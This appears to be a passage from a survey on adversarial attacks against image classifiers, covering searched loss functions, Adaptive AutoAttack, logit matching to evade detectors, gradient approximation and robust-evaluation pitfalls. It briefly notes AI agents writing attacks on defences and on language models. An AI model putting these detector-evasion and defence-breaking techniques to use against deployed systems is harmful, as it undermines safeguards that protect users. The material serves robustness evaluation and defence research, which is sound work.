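BS2 has the same value on both sides of the boundary and is higher on the boundary itself, where the two largest logits are equal. For the logits 1.5, 1.5, 0 and −1, it reaches 0.623. An attack with BS2 therefore moves the image towards the boundary, and can cross it because each step has a fixed size. The next step may bring the image back.

The attack therefore has to save any image it finds that fools the classifier. In the table, the correctly classified image in the second row has a higher BS2 than the adversarial example in the last row, so an attack that kept only the image with the highest loss would discard the adversarial example.

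While the classifier is right, the gradients of both CE and BS2 lower the leading logit and raise the others. The odd inner term in BS2, $2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5h)$, changes how BS2 divides that increase among the wrong classes.

| Logits, true class first | Loss | Strongest rival | Third class | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | CE | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | BS2 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
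| 1.5, 1.4, 0, −1 | CE | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| 1.5, 1.4, 0, −1 | BS2 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

BS2 spreads its effect over the rival classes almost exactly as CE does when the true class is well ahead, but concentrates on the strongest rival, as the margin loss does, when the top two classes are nearly level. Antoniou and colleagues did roughly the same thing by switching from CE to the margin loss during a run, but BS2 makes the change within one formula and separately for each image, when that image gets close to the boundary.

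If this is why BS2 works, simply switching between the two standard losses should give similar results, and it does. Three of the models Xia and colleagues used to test BS2 also appear in the results of Antoniou and colleagues. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255, with 100 steps.

| Model | Best single hand-made loss | CE, then margin | PGD with BS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 51.77 | 50.29 | 50.11 |
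| Carmon2019 | 60.60 | 60.00 | 59.80 |
| Hendrycks2019 | 56.39 | 55.41 | 55.20 |

Switching achieved 75% to 89% of BS2's gain over the best single loss. The two papers may have used different step sizes, so the remaining difference of about 0.2 points could have more than one cause.

### Closer to the 0-1 loss, or easier to maximise?

Xia and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of the searched losses. One is that these losses agree better with the 0-1 loss, which would reduce the surrogate gap. The other is that PGD can maximise them more easily, which would reduce the optimisation gap.

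Their evidence is a set of loss-surface plots for one model, Wong2020. For each plot, they took an image on which a hand-made loss failed and a searched loss succeeded. The two attacks change the image differently, and the plot shows the value of each loss as each change goes from zero to full strength. In one example, CE was highest where the classifier was still right, so maximising it would not have caused a mistake. In another, the hand-made loss agreed with the 0-1 loss, but PGD had not reached the region where both were high.

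These plots can illustrate the two explanations but can't show how often either applies, because Xia and colleagues used only images on which the searched loss had done better. Each plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, and it passes through an adversarial example found with the searched loss. Part of the slice may lie outside the budget, because two full-strength changes can add up to twice the allowed amount.

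BS3 agrees well with the 0-1 loss. Its first factor gives the leading class a smaller weight than the others, and the term $2q$ picks out the true class's weight. With four classes, this weight is about 0.11 when the true class is clearly ahead and 0.30 when it is clearly behind, which is why BS3 jumps at the boundary in the earlier table. BS2 and BS5 can't do this because they don't use the label, so their values stay the same when the true class and its rival trade places. Xia and colleagues note that BS5 resembles the 0-1 loss only on the part of the surface that rises from the original image. Yet BS2, BS3 and BS5 gave almost the same results on the seven unseen models, so close agreement on both sides of the boundary can't be necessary for those results.

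There is also a theoretical reason to think the searched formulas do better because they are easier to optimise. Robey and colleagues proved that the margin has no surrogate gap, so any loss that beats it must do so through a better search for adversarial examples. The margin was the best hand-made loss on five of the seven unseen models at 8/255, so on those five the searched formulas' lead can't come from closer agreement with the 0-1 loss. On Engstrom2019 and Wong2020, where CE was best, either explanation could apply.

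A more direct test would use all the images on which the two losses gave different results, including those where only the hand-made loss succeeded. For each one, the evaluator would compare the value of the hand-made loss at the two final images. If it is higher at the adversarial example, PGD failed to maximise it. If it is higher at the image the classifier still gets right, the loss itself is at fault, because it scored a failed attack above a successful one.

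### What later searches have looked for

Hand-made losses have improved since 2021, and AutoLoss-AR's baselines didn't include the margin on probabilities, which GAMA had used in 2020. Xie and colleagues later built attacks on that loss. On the WRN-28-10 model that both groups tested, their strongest attack with 100 steps reduced robust accuracy to 67.33%. The best single loss or combination of separate runs in the MOS-Attack tests, with 50 steps per run, reduced it to 67.56%. So a carefully designed attack with a hand-made loss can be about as strong as one with a searched formula.

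No later work seems to have repeated the search for new loss formulas for attacks on image classifiers. In their October 2026 survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues write that evolutionary attacks and defences mainly search over perturbations, prompts, training data, network designs and policies. Other automatic methods keep the loss and change something else. For example, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) trains a small neural network to choose each step from the gradient of a fixed loss. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) does search over losses, but only combinations of existing ones.

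Researchers have continued to search for loss formulas to use in training. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) uses trees much like AutoLoss-AR's to find a loss for training image generators. *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) evolves a loss for training classifiers, using made-up pairs of predictions and labels instead of real images.

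Language models could replace the random changes to trees with edits to program code. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model this way to design attacks on classifiers that return only the predicted class. The language model writes a function that proposes the next image from the original, the best adversarial example so far and random noise. A test program runs each function on CIFAR-10 and scores it by the average $\ell_2$ distance between the original and adversarial images. For crossover, the prompt gives the language model two functions to combine. These attacks do not use the gradient of a loss, and Guo, Liu and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work.

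*Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (Kang, Wu and Wang, 2025) also uses a language model to write whole attacks, but these corrupt the training data of models that keep learning new classes. *Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to rewrite the search algorithm for attacks on language models but keeps the loss the same.

A better loss wouldn't solve the main problem in attacking many defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents on attacking 51 published implementations of image defences. The most successful agent got 31 of them to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and cut accuracy by at least half on 11. Most of its failures therefore came before the choice of loss could matter. The agents used models from early 2025, and current ones would probably get further.

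A language model could replace the crossover and mutation steps in AutoLoss-AR with little change to the scoring, but the scoring may limit what such a search can find. In *EvoRank* (2026), a language model rewrote losses for training systems that rank search results. The possible gains were smaller than the noise in any test quick enough to run during the search, and the resulting losses did not transfer. AutoLoss-AR's gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points are also close to the noise in a test on 1,000 images. Its formulas did transfer, but if a new search started from them, the remaining improvements would probably be smaller, and each candidate would need to be scored on more images.

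## Fitting the attack to one defended model

The losses described so far reward an attack for pushing the classifier towards a wrong answer. These losses may not be enough against defences that reject suspicious images, alter the image before classifying it, or contain layers that make the gradient unreliable. Researchers call an attack designed for one defence an adaptive attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences using only well-known techniques. They needed nine different objective functions, according to *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Chengyuan Yao and colleagues, 2021).

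### When a wrong answer isn't enough

One of the 13, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. If the lead shrinks too much, the defence rejects the image as adversarial. The table illustrates this with invented logits for the predicted class and one other class.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
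|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Adversarial example just past the boundary | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the defence accepts the ordinary image and rejects both adversarial examples. PGD keeps raising its loss after the image is misclassified, so the wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead. More steps with CE or the margin would not help, because they would increase that lead. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops near the boundary, where noise easily restores the true class. This is a surrogate gap between the loss and the detector's rule, rather than between the loss and the class boundary.

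Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave PGD a different aim. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. This loss, called logit matching, gives the adversarial example the same confidence as an ordinary image. Roth and colleagues had claimed that their defence detected 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. With logit matching, it detected 17% when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Tramèr and colleagues then made the attack match the logits under noise as well, and the defence detected none of the adversarial examples, although it still rejected some ordinary images. They expect logit matching to work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, whose logits are hard to push into the pattern of another image.

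For some defences, the attack needs a better gradient estimate rather than a new loss. To attack Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's discontinuous classifier, Tramèr and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This took two million copies per image and reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 0.16%.

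Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Yao and colleagues noticed that the strategies had many parts in common and wrote a program that searches for combinations of those parts.

### A grammar of attacks

The program, Adaptive AutoAttack, shares its name and abbreviation (A³) with an unrelated method by Ye Liu and colleagues. Yao and colleagues define the program's search space with a grammar, a set of rules for building an attack from smaller parts.

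An attack can be any of eight algorithms: FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, or NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. The rules allow the program to randomise an attack, repeat it, limit its running time or average its gradient over several passes through a randomised model. The program can also run several attacks in sequence, each independently on the original image. This makes the sequence an ensemble, unlike the chained attacks in Composite Adversarial Attack's policies.

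For most of the algorithms, the program also chooses a loss. It has five formulas: CE, the margin, DLR, logit matching and L1, which uses the score of a single class. Each can take one of three forms. For L1, with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the three forms are:

| Form | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | $-z_y$ |
| Targeted | $z_t$ |
| Difference of the two | $z_t - z_y$ |

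CE always uses probabilities, while the other formulas can use either logits or probabilities. That makes 27 combinations, not counting the choice of how many wrong classes to target. Familiar ones include the difference form of L1 on logits, which is MultiTargeted's loss, and the untargeted margin on probabilities, which appears in GAMA.

The program can also compute perturbations on an altered copy of the network, called a surrogate network, and then check them on the real defended model. For example, it can remove a layer whose input and output have the same dimensions. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke took the logarithm of the exponential of its outputs, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

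The other change is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It runs the original layer in the forward pass, but replaces it with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. For example, a layer that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If BPDA treats rounding as the identity function in the backward pass, the gradient passes through unchanged. Adaptive AutoAttack can use the identity or one of two small networks that it trains to imitate the layer.

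The best substitute depends on the layer. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under APGD-CE with 50 iterations. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a list of zeros and ones, and JPEG is the common image compression method.

| Substitute in the backward pass | Thermometer encoding | JPEG and a layer that distorts the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5 | 9.6 |
| One convolution | 8.9 | 10.3 |
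| Two convolutions | 3.7 | 14.9 |

The larger network works best for thermometer encoding because the identity function can't approximate how the encoding changes the image. JPEG output looks much like its input, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained networks did worse on JPEG because they overfitted to limited data.

### The search, with numbers

Adaptive AutoAttack first chooses the surrogate network. Using APGD-CE as a test attack, it tries every place where BPDA could apply and then every layer it could remove. It searches for the attacks and losses only afterwards, so if CE works badly on a defence, the program may choose a poor surrogate before it tries another loss.

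It then searches for three attacks, one after another. For each, it draws 100 images that no earlier attack has broken and tries 64 candidate attacks on them. A parameter estimator proposes the candidates, favouring settings similar to those that have scored well. A candidate's score is the share of images it breaks, with the CE value as a tie-breaker. Candidates that exceed their time limit, usually between half a second and three seconds per image, are disqualified.

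The program uses successive halving because testing all 64 candidates on thousands of images would take too long. In this version, each round keeps the best quarter of the candidates, rather than half, and tests them on twice as many images.

| Round | Candidates | Images | Attack runs | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1 |

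Suppose candidate P breaks 40 of the first 100 images, candidate Q breaks 36, and both are among the best 16. In round 2, the program adds another 100 images, and P breaks 33 of them while Q breaks 41. Q now leads 77 to 73. Changes like this are common, because a success rate of 40% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points. Keeping 16 candidates gives Q a chance to overtake P.

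The three rounds take 11,200 attack runs, compared with 25,600 for testing every candidate on 400 images. The program then runs the winner on all the unbroken images, removes those the attack breaks, and starts again on the rest. It chooses attacks greedily, as AutoAE does, but doesn't divide an attack's success by the computation it uses. When no candidate breaks any of the remaining images, the program uses the tie-breaker to choose, so some sequences end with an attack as weak as FGSM.

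The parameter estimator helps modestly. On nine defences, it found attacks about 1.3% better on average than random search did with the same number of trials. Adding useless options to the search space did little harm. When Yao and colleagues made the space four times larger by adding eight random attacks and four random losses, average robust accuracy on eight defences rose from 9.96% to 10.30%. It fell back to 9.97% when they allowed 96 trials instead of 64.

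### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues report that Adaptive AutoAttack produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 CIFAR-10 defences. These figures are percentage-point differences in robust accuracy. On the defence with the largest gain, robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 26.87% under Adaptive AutoAttack. The relative increase in successful attacks would be about 227%, because the error rate rose from 22.36% to 73.13%.

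The table shows the ten defences, with robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and others, 2017 (detector) | 4/255 | 6.17 | 3.04 | 3.13 |
| Guo and others, 2018 (transformed images) | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 | 10.16 |
| Xiao and others, 2020 | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 | 8.71 |
| Xiao and others, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 | 47.21 |
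| Xiao and others, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 3.09 |
| Stutz and others, 2020 (detector) | 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 | 50.77 |
| JEM with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 | 10.03 |
| Wu and others, 2020, with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 | 7.54 |
| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29 | 13.45 | 8.84 |
| Hu and others, 2019 (detector) | 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 | 3.18 |

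Adaptive AutoAttack's two largest gains depended on special settings. The 47.21-point gain required a limit of 30 seconds per image, and under the usual limit the gain was 1.35 points. The 50.77-point gain required eight attacks, while the usual three gained 38.10 points. With the usual settings, Adaptive AutoAttack gained at least three points on nine defences.

For defences with a detector, an adversarial example counts only if the detector accepts it. The calculation leaves out any image for which the detector rejects both the original and the perturbed version, so the percentages for the three detectors are not shares of all test images.

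On the other 14 defences, the two programs' results were close, ranging from 0.68 points in favour of Adaptive AutoAttack to 0.37 points in favour of AutoAttack. Five of the 14 were leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, and on those the results differed by at most 0.08 points. AutoAttack's 0.37-point lead was on Feature Scatter. Adaptive AutoAttack's search space includes AutoAttack's attacks, so its search can miss a combination available to it. An evaluator who uses Adaptive AutoAttack should also run AutoAttack and combine the results.

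The attacks that Yao and colleagues found for these 14 defences were on average 1.95 times as fast as AutoAttack, excluding the time spent searching for them. On the top RobustBench model, for example, AutoAttack took 818 minutes, while Adaptive AutoAttack took 226 minutes to run its attacks and 761 to find them. With search time included, Adaptive AutoAttack was slower on all 24 defences. The speed-up is still useful to someone who runs the same attacks repeatedly, such as a developer testing small changes to a defence.

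### How much comes from the loss?

The gains in the table come from different parts of the search. For JEM with JPEG and reverse sigmoid layers, nearly all of the gain comes from the change to the network. The reverse sigmoid layer distorts the outputs to obscure the gradient. Yao and colleagues also tested JEM without the two layers. AutoAttack left the plain version with 5.15% accuracy and the layered version with 15.27%, so the layers seemed to give ten points of protection. Adaptive AutoAttack, which removed both layers from its surrogate, left the two versions with 5.16% and 5.24% respectively. AutoAttack had BPDA in this test, so the non-differentiable JPEG layer alone can't explain its failure.

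For the adversarially trained classifier by Xiao and others at 4/255, the attack's success depended on how it obtained its gradient. Under the usual time limit, one of the three attacks was APGD with the untargeted margin on probabilities, and together the three left robust accuracy at 63.56%. With 30 seconds per image, the program selected the same loss but obtained the gradient with NES. Robust accuracy fell by 46 points to 17.70%, which a better loss can't explain. The attack took 2,280 minutes and the search another 1,548.

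Two of the detectors are the clearest cases for fitting the loss. One, by Stutz and others, rejects images that the classifier labels with low confidence, so it catches attacks that stop just past the class boundary. Adaptive AutoAttack chose two versions of Square Attack with DLR, and APGD with the margin on probabilities, which keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. This margin loss resembles the objective that Stutz and others designed by hand for their own defence. Their best combination of attacks left 31.6% robust accuracy, compared with 39.54% for Adaptive AutoAttack's three attacks and 26.87% for its eight.

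An attack on the detector by Hu and others does worse if it makes the classifier too confident. The program chose targeted PGD with an L1 loss on probabilities, a fairly weak attack that avoids overconfident predictions. None of the attacks in the search space takes the detector into account. The program keeps whichever ones get past it, so the loss differs from detector to detector. An expert could still do better against this detector, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0% with a hand-built attack.

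The gains on the random-rotation defences are harder to attribute. On JEM with random rotation, the new attacks ran for 374 minutes and AutoAttack for 114, so some of the 8.84-point gain may come from extra computation.

Yao and colleagues also ran the search with only CE and L1, in their simplest forms, and the score fell by 3.0% on average. In another test, they kept the losses fixed and tuned the other settings of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The tuned attacks lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points more on average than the best of the four at default settings, and by 17.7 points more on one defence. Tuned PGD typically took more and larger steps. These results show that comparing losses at default settings can be misleading, but they don't prove that step sizes matter more than losses, because the two tests had different starting points.

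CE did poorly in the search. Across the 24 defences, the first attack in the sequence used the margin loss nine times, L1 six times, DLR five times and CE twice. For the other two defences, the first attack was FAB, which has its own objective. Logit matching never came first. It had worked very well against the detector by Roth and colleagues, but that detector wasn't among the 24.

### Tuning one attack for each model

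HO-FMN is a narrower alternative that keeps one attack algorithm, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), and tunes its parts for each model. FMN, which has the same aim as FAB, alternates between a gradient step on the image and a change to the budget. At the start of a run, the budget shrinks by 5% if the current image fools the classifier and grows by 5% if it doesn't. These changes get smaller as the run goes on.

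*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose CE, the margin or DLR as the loss. Each loss can be paired with gradient descent under either of two step-size schedules, or with either of two adaptive optimisers, which gives 12 configurations. For each configuration, it runs 32 trials on batches of 128 images. The first eight use roughly random settings, and Bayesian optimisation chooses the settings for the other 24. The search looks for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds on a single GPU, so all 12 would take a little under an hour.

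The loss appeared to matter a great deal in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, an earlier version by Floris, Mura and colleagues. The table gives the average robust accuracy of nine CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 after the attack was tuned. Under AutoAttack, these models average 64%.

| Optimiser and step schedule | Margin | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, smaller steps when progress stops | 64% | 96% |
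| Adam, smaller steps at set points | 67% | 83% |
| Gradient descent, steps shrinking smoothly | 67% | 90% |

But results in the later version suggest that CE wasn't the only problem. On a WRN-28-10 model tested in both papers, gradient descent with CE and smoothly shrinking steps left the model with 86% robust accuracy in the earlier version. In the later one, the same combination found a median perturbation of 13.25/255, almost as small as the 13.20/255 found with DLR. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different measures. Mura and colleagues also changed how the attack scales its gradient and where its budget starts, and these changes probably helped CE a great deal.

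DLR was usually the best loss in the later version. Gradient descent with DLR and a smoothly shrinking step size was the best configuration on six of nine CIFAR-10 models and among the top three on the others. Mura and colleagues explain that DLR varies less with the scale of a model's logits, which makes the step size easier to tune.

On 1,000 test images per dataset, the tuned attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the better of APGD-CE and APGD-DLR on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. Mura and colleagues didn't compare it with the full AutoAttack ensemble. In their timing test, one run of the tuned attack, which covers every budget, took about 5 seconds. APGD took about 20 seconds to find minimum perturbations by repeated runs at different budgets. These times don't include tuning.

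HO-FMN can't remove a layer or replace its gradient, and Mura and colleagues tested it only on models trained to be robust. It can therefore strengthen a gradient attack on an ordinary robust model, but is unlikely to help much against a defence that makes gradients useless.

### Agents that write the attack

Adaptive AutoAttack can combine only the parts its designers supplied, whereas a language-model agent can read a defence's code and write its own attack. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues give an agent the defence's source code, optionally the paper that describes it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The agent must return perturbed versions of the images, and it breaks the defence if they cut accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the unaltered images.

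Besides the 51 published defences, the benchmark includes 24 from an online course, whose designers rewrote them to be easy to analyse. The table gives the share of each group that the agents broke, according to the version Carlini and colleagues presented in July 2025.

| Attacker | Course defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
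| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models do about equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the published ones. The best agent in the March 2025 version of the paper broke 21% of the published defences, and current agents would probably break more than the 37% in the table.

In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures were the kind that Tramèr and colleagues warn about. One agent replaced a non-differentiable defence's gradient with the gradient of the sum of the pixel values, which gave PGD an unhelpful direction to follow. Agents also failed to fix obfuscated gradients when PGD made no progress.

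Breaking a defence on this benchmark is easier than measuring its robustness. An agent that cuts accuracy from 90% to 44% succeeds, even if a better attack would cut it to zero. The benchmark therefore shows whether an agent can expose a defence whose robustness was seriously overestimated, but not whether it can improve on AutoAttack by a point or two.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that Adaptive AutoAttack could take over the trial and error, but that finding truly new attacks was "currently out of reach for fully automated techniques". That is no longer true of attacks on language models. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have devised algorithms that outperform all the existing ones they were compared with. Breaking image defences may require less invention. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences with known techniques, and the difficult part was working out which to use against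 each defence.

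## Checking and reporting the result

A fixed ensemble, an automatic search and an agent that writes its own attack all produce changed images that the model misclassifies. An evaluator can check this evidence without trusting the attack that produced it.

### Three checks on every image

1. Measure the change from the original image. It must fit the perturbation budget, and every pixel value must stay in the valid range. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 252 still can't rise to 260, because the scale ends at 255.
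2. Save the image in exactly the form in which the model classified it.
3. Load the saved image, run it through the complete original model and confirm that the answer is wrong.

The second check matters because attacks compute with decimals, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. Under a budget of 0.031, a pixel value of 100 can rise to 107.9. Saving the image rounds this to 108, which is outside the budget. Rounding can also cause a misclassified image to be classified correctly again. The evaluator should either save the decimals or round first and then repeat the other two checks.

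The third check matters most when the attack was run on an altered copy of the model, as it can be in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a network without its JPEG compression step, then gave the resulting images to the full defence. Many images that fooled the copy didn't fool the defence, which kept 51% accuracy against APGD with CE and 70% against APGD with DLR. An attack on the whole defence, with an approximate gradient for the compression step, reduced its accuracy to 1%.

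Attack software can also discard images that fool the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated one published evaluation, this happened on 23% of the images. Similarly, AutoAttack returned the unaltered image if it failed to fool the model it was attacking. If that model was a copy of the one being evaluated, the evaluator lost a perturbed image that might have fooled the original. A small wrapper around the attack code can prevent both errors by recording the best image found at any step.

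### Searching on the test images

An attack tuned on the test images still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the model is deterministic. Each success is a counterexample that anyone can check, however many attempts failed before it. Tuning a classifier on its test images, by contrast, makes its accuracy look better than it is.

If 480 of 1,000 test images have no adversarial example within the budget, an evaluator could try 10,000 losses on all 1,000, keep every success, and still never measure a robust accuracy below 48%. Yao and colleagues can therefore let their program choose attacks using the same images on which they report the result.

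Showing that the chosen loss works elsewhere requires separate evidence. Suppose 100 candidate losses would each break half of all images. If their results were independent, the best of them would break about 54% of a sample of 1,000 by luck. Those 540 adversarial examples are real, but the same loss would break only about 50% of the next sample. In practice, losses tend to break many of the same images, so the effect is smaller.

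To test a searched loss or policy fairly, the evaluator should fix its formula, order, step sizes and restarts, then run it on images and models that played no part in the search. This checks whether the loss succeeded by chance on the original images or exploits a peculiarity of the original model. Models often used to test attacks are a poor choice here. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tried new attacks so often on two well-known defences that some attacks may already overfit to them.

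*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing attacks on equal terms. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, including those used in restarts. The benchmark scores each attack against the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image, using the same kind of area score as Scionis and colleagues. It then averages the scores over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models, because a ranking based on one model could favour an attack tailored to it. No attack got a perfect average score, which supports the use of ensembles.

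Cinà and colleagues also found that versions of the same attack can score very differently. With $\ell_1$ budgets on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version made five restarts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before it could try smaller budgets. With $\ell_\infty$ budgets on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. They point out that the original used CE and AdvLib's version used DLR. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since these two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10. A report should therefore name the library, its version and any default settings, including the loss.

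### Models that answer at random

A single wrong answer from a randomised model does not prove that an image is adversarial. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that such a model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so a fixed set of adversarial examples has no clear meaning.

If a model classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that it does so on all $N$ independent runs is $p^N$. The table shows what happens if the model errs on 5% of runs for every image and the evaluator counts an image as broken after any error.

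| Tries per image | Images counted as broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that its own randomised classifier will probably misclassify even an unaltered image at least once if the evaluator tests it often enough. The usual ensemble rule counts these chance failures as successful attacks, and so does any attack that checks the classifier's answer after every step. The size of the resulting error depends on how the mistakes are spread across images. If the model always misclassified the same 5% of images and never the rest, repeated testing would not change the measured accuracy.

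Some real attackers can resubmit an image until it gets through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness weakens a defence against such attackers. An evaluator measuring this threat should state the number of tries and give the failure rate of unaltered images over the same number. Otherwise a reader can't tell the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition.

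For ordinary robust accuracy, the evaluator should finish the attack, save one image, and then estimate how often the model misclassifies it on fresh runs. If several attacks each produce a candidate, the evaluator should choose between them with one set of runs and estimate the error rate with another. If 20 candidates each have a true error rate of 5% and the evaluator tests each one 20 times, there is a 79% chance that the model will misclassify at least one of them three or more times, giving it an apparent error rate of at least 15%.

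In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) use this approach on purification defences, which try to remove a perturbation with a random generative process before classifying the image. They save the final or highest-loss image from an attack instead of the first one that fooled the model, because the first success tends to have a low loss and may have happened by chance. They then purify the saved image 50 times and classify it by the average logits.

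An earlier attack, DiffAttack, looked much weaker when retested. Its published result was 46.88% robust accuracy on one diffusion-based defence. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and retested its saved images, they got 55.49% with one fresh run per image and 61.57% with 50. The original evaluation therefore probably overstated the attack's success, although some of the difference may come from the choice of images, since accuracy on unaltered images also differed slightly. Du and colleagues' own attack, which computes the exact gradient through the whole purification process, reduced robust accuracy to 42.75%, so the defence was less robust than DiffAttack's published figure suggested.

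Averaging also changes what the evaluator measures. If a model misclassifies an image on 30% of runs, an attacker with one try succeeds 30% of the time, but the average over 50 runs will usually give the right class. Evaluators should state whether their figure applies to single runs or to averaged predictions. Robust accuracy varies less between trials when predictions are averaged. In three trials on the same 60 images, it ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

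Fixing the random seed makes a randomised model deterministic, which helps to test whether the attack works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that an attack is probably not working properly if it still fails with the randomness fixed. When Lucas and colleagues attacked a diffusion-based defence with APGD, the defence kept 88% accuracy in its random form but 67% when it used the same noise every time. Images that fool the fixed version still need to be tested on fresh runs of the random version before they count as successes against it.

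### When every loss fails for the same reason

Several losses can give similar estimates of robust accuracy that are all far too high, because they depend on the same gradient. Pintor and colleagues re-examined published defences on 100 images each, and found and fixed faults in the original attacks. The table shows five of their results as robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
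|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Xiao, Zhong and Zheng | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Detector by Yu and others | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Running both CE and DLR would have been enough to expose distillation and the last two defences, although distillation needed one loss and the last two needed the other. On the other two defences, both losses gave figures that were too high because the gradients were erratic. The fix included averaging over randomly shifted copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. The answers of the defence with random transformations vary between runs, so its 0% should also be confirmed on fresh runs.

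Pintor and colleagues turned such faults into six automatic tests.

| Sign of failure | How to detect it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Use an approximate gradient for the layer responsible |
| Erratic loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 very close points | Average over random copies |
| Lost success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the last one doesn't | Return the best image |
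| Unfinished search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Change the step size or add steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the copy but not the original | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even with unlimited perturbations | Change the loss |

For example, if the best loss rises from 0 to 10 during a run and the last ten steps contribute 0.3, their share of the rise is 3% and the search is unfinished. The first two tests need only about ten images and should come before the full attack. The last test is useful because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack.

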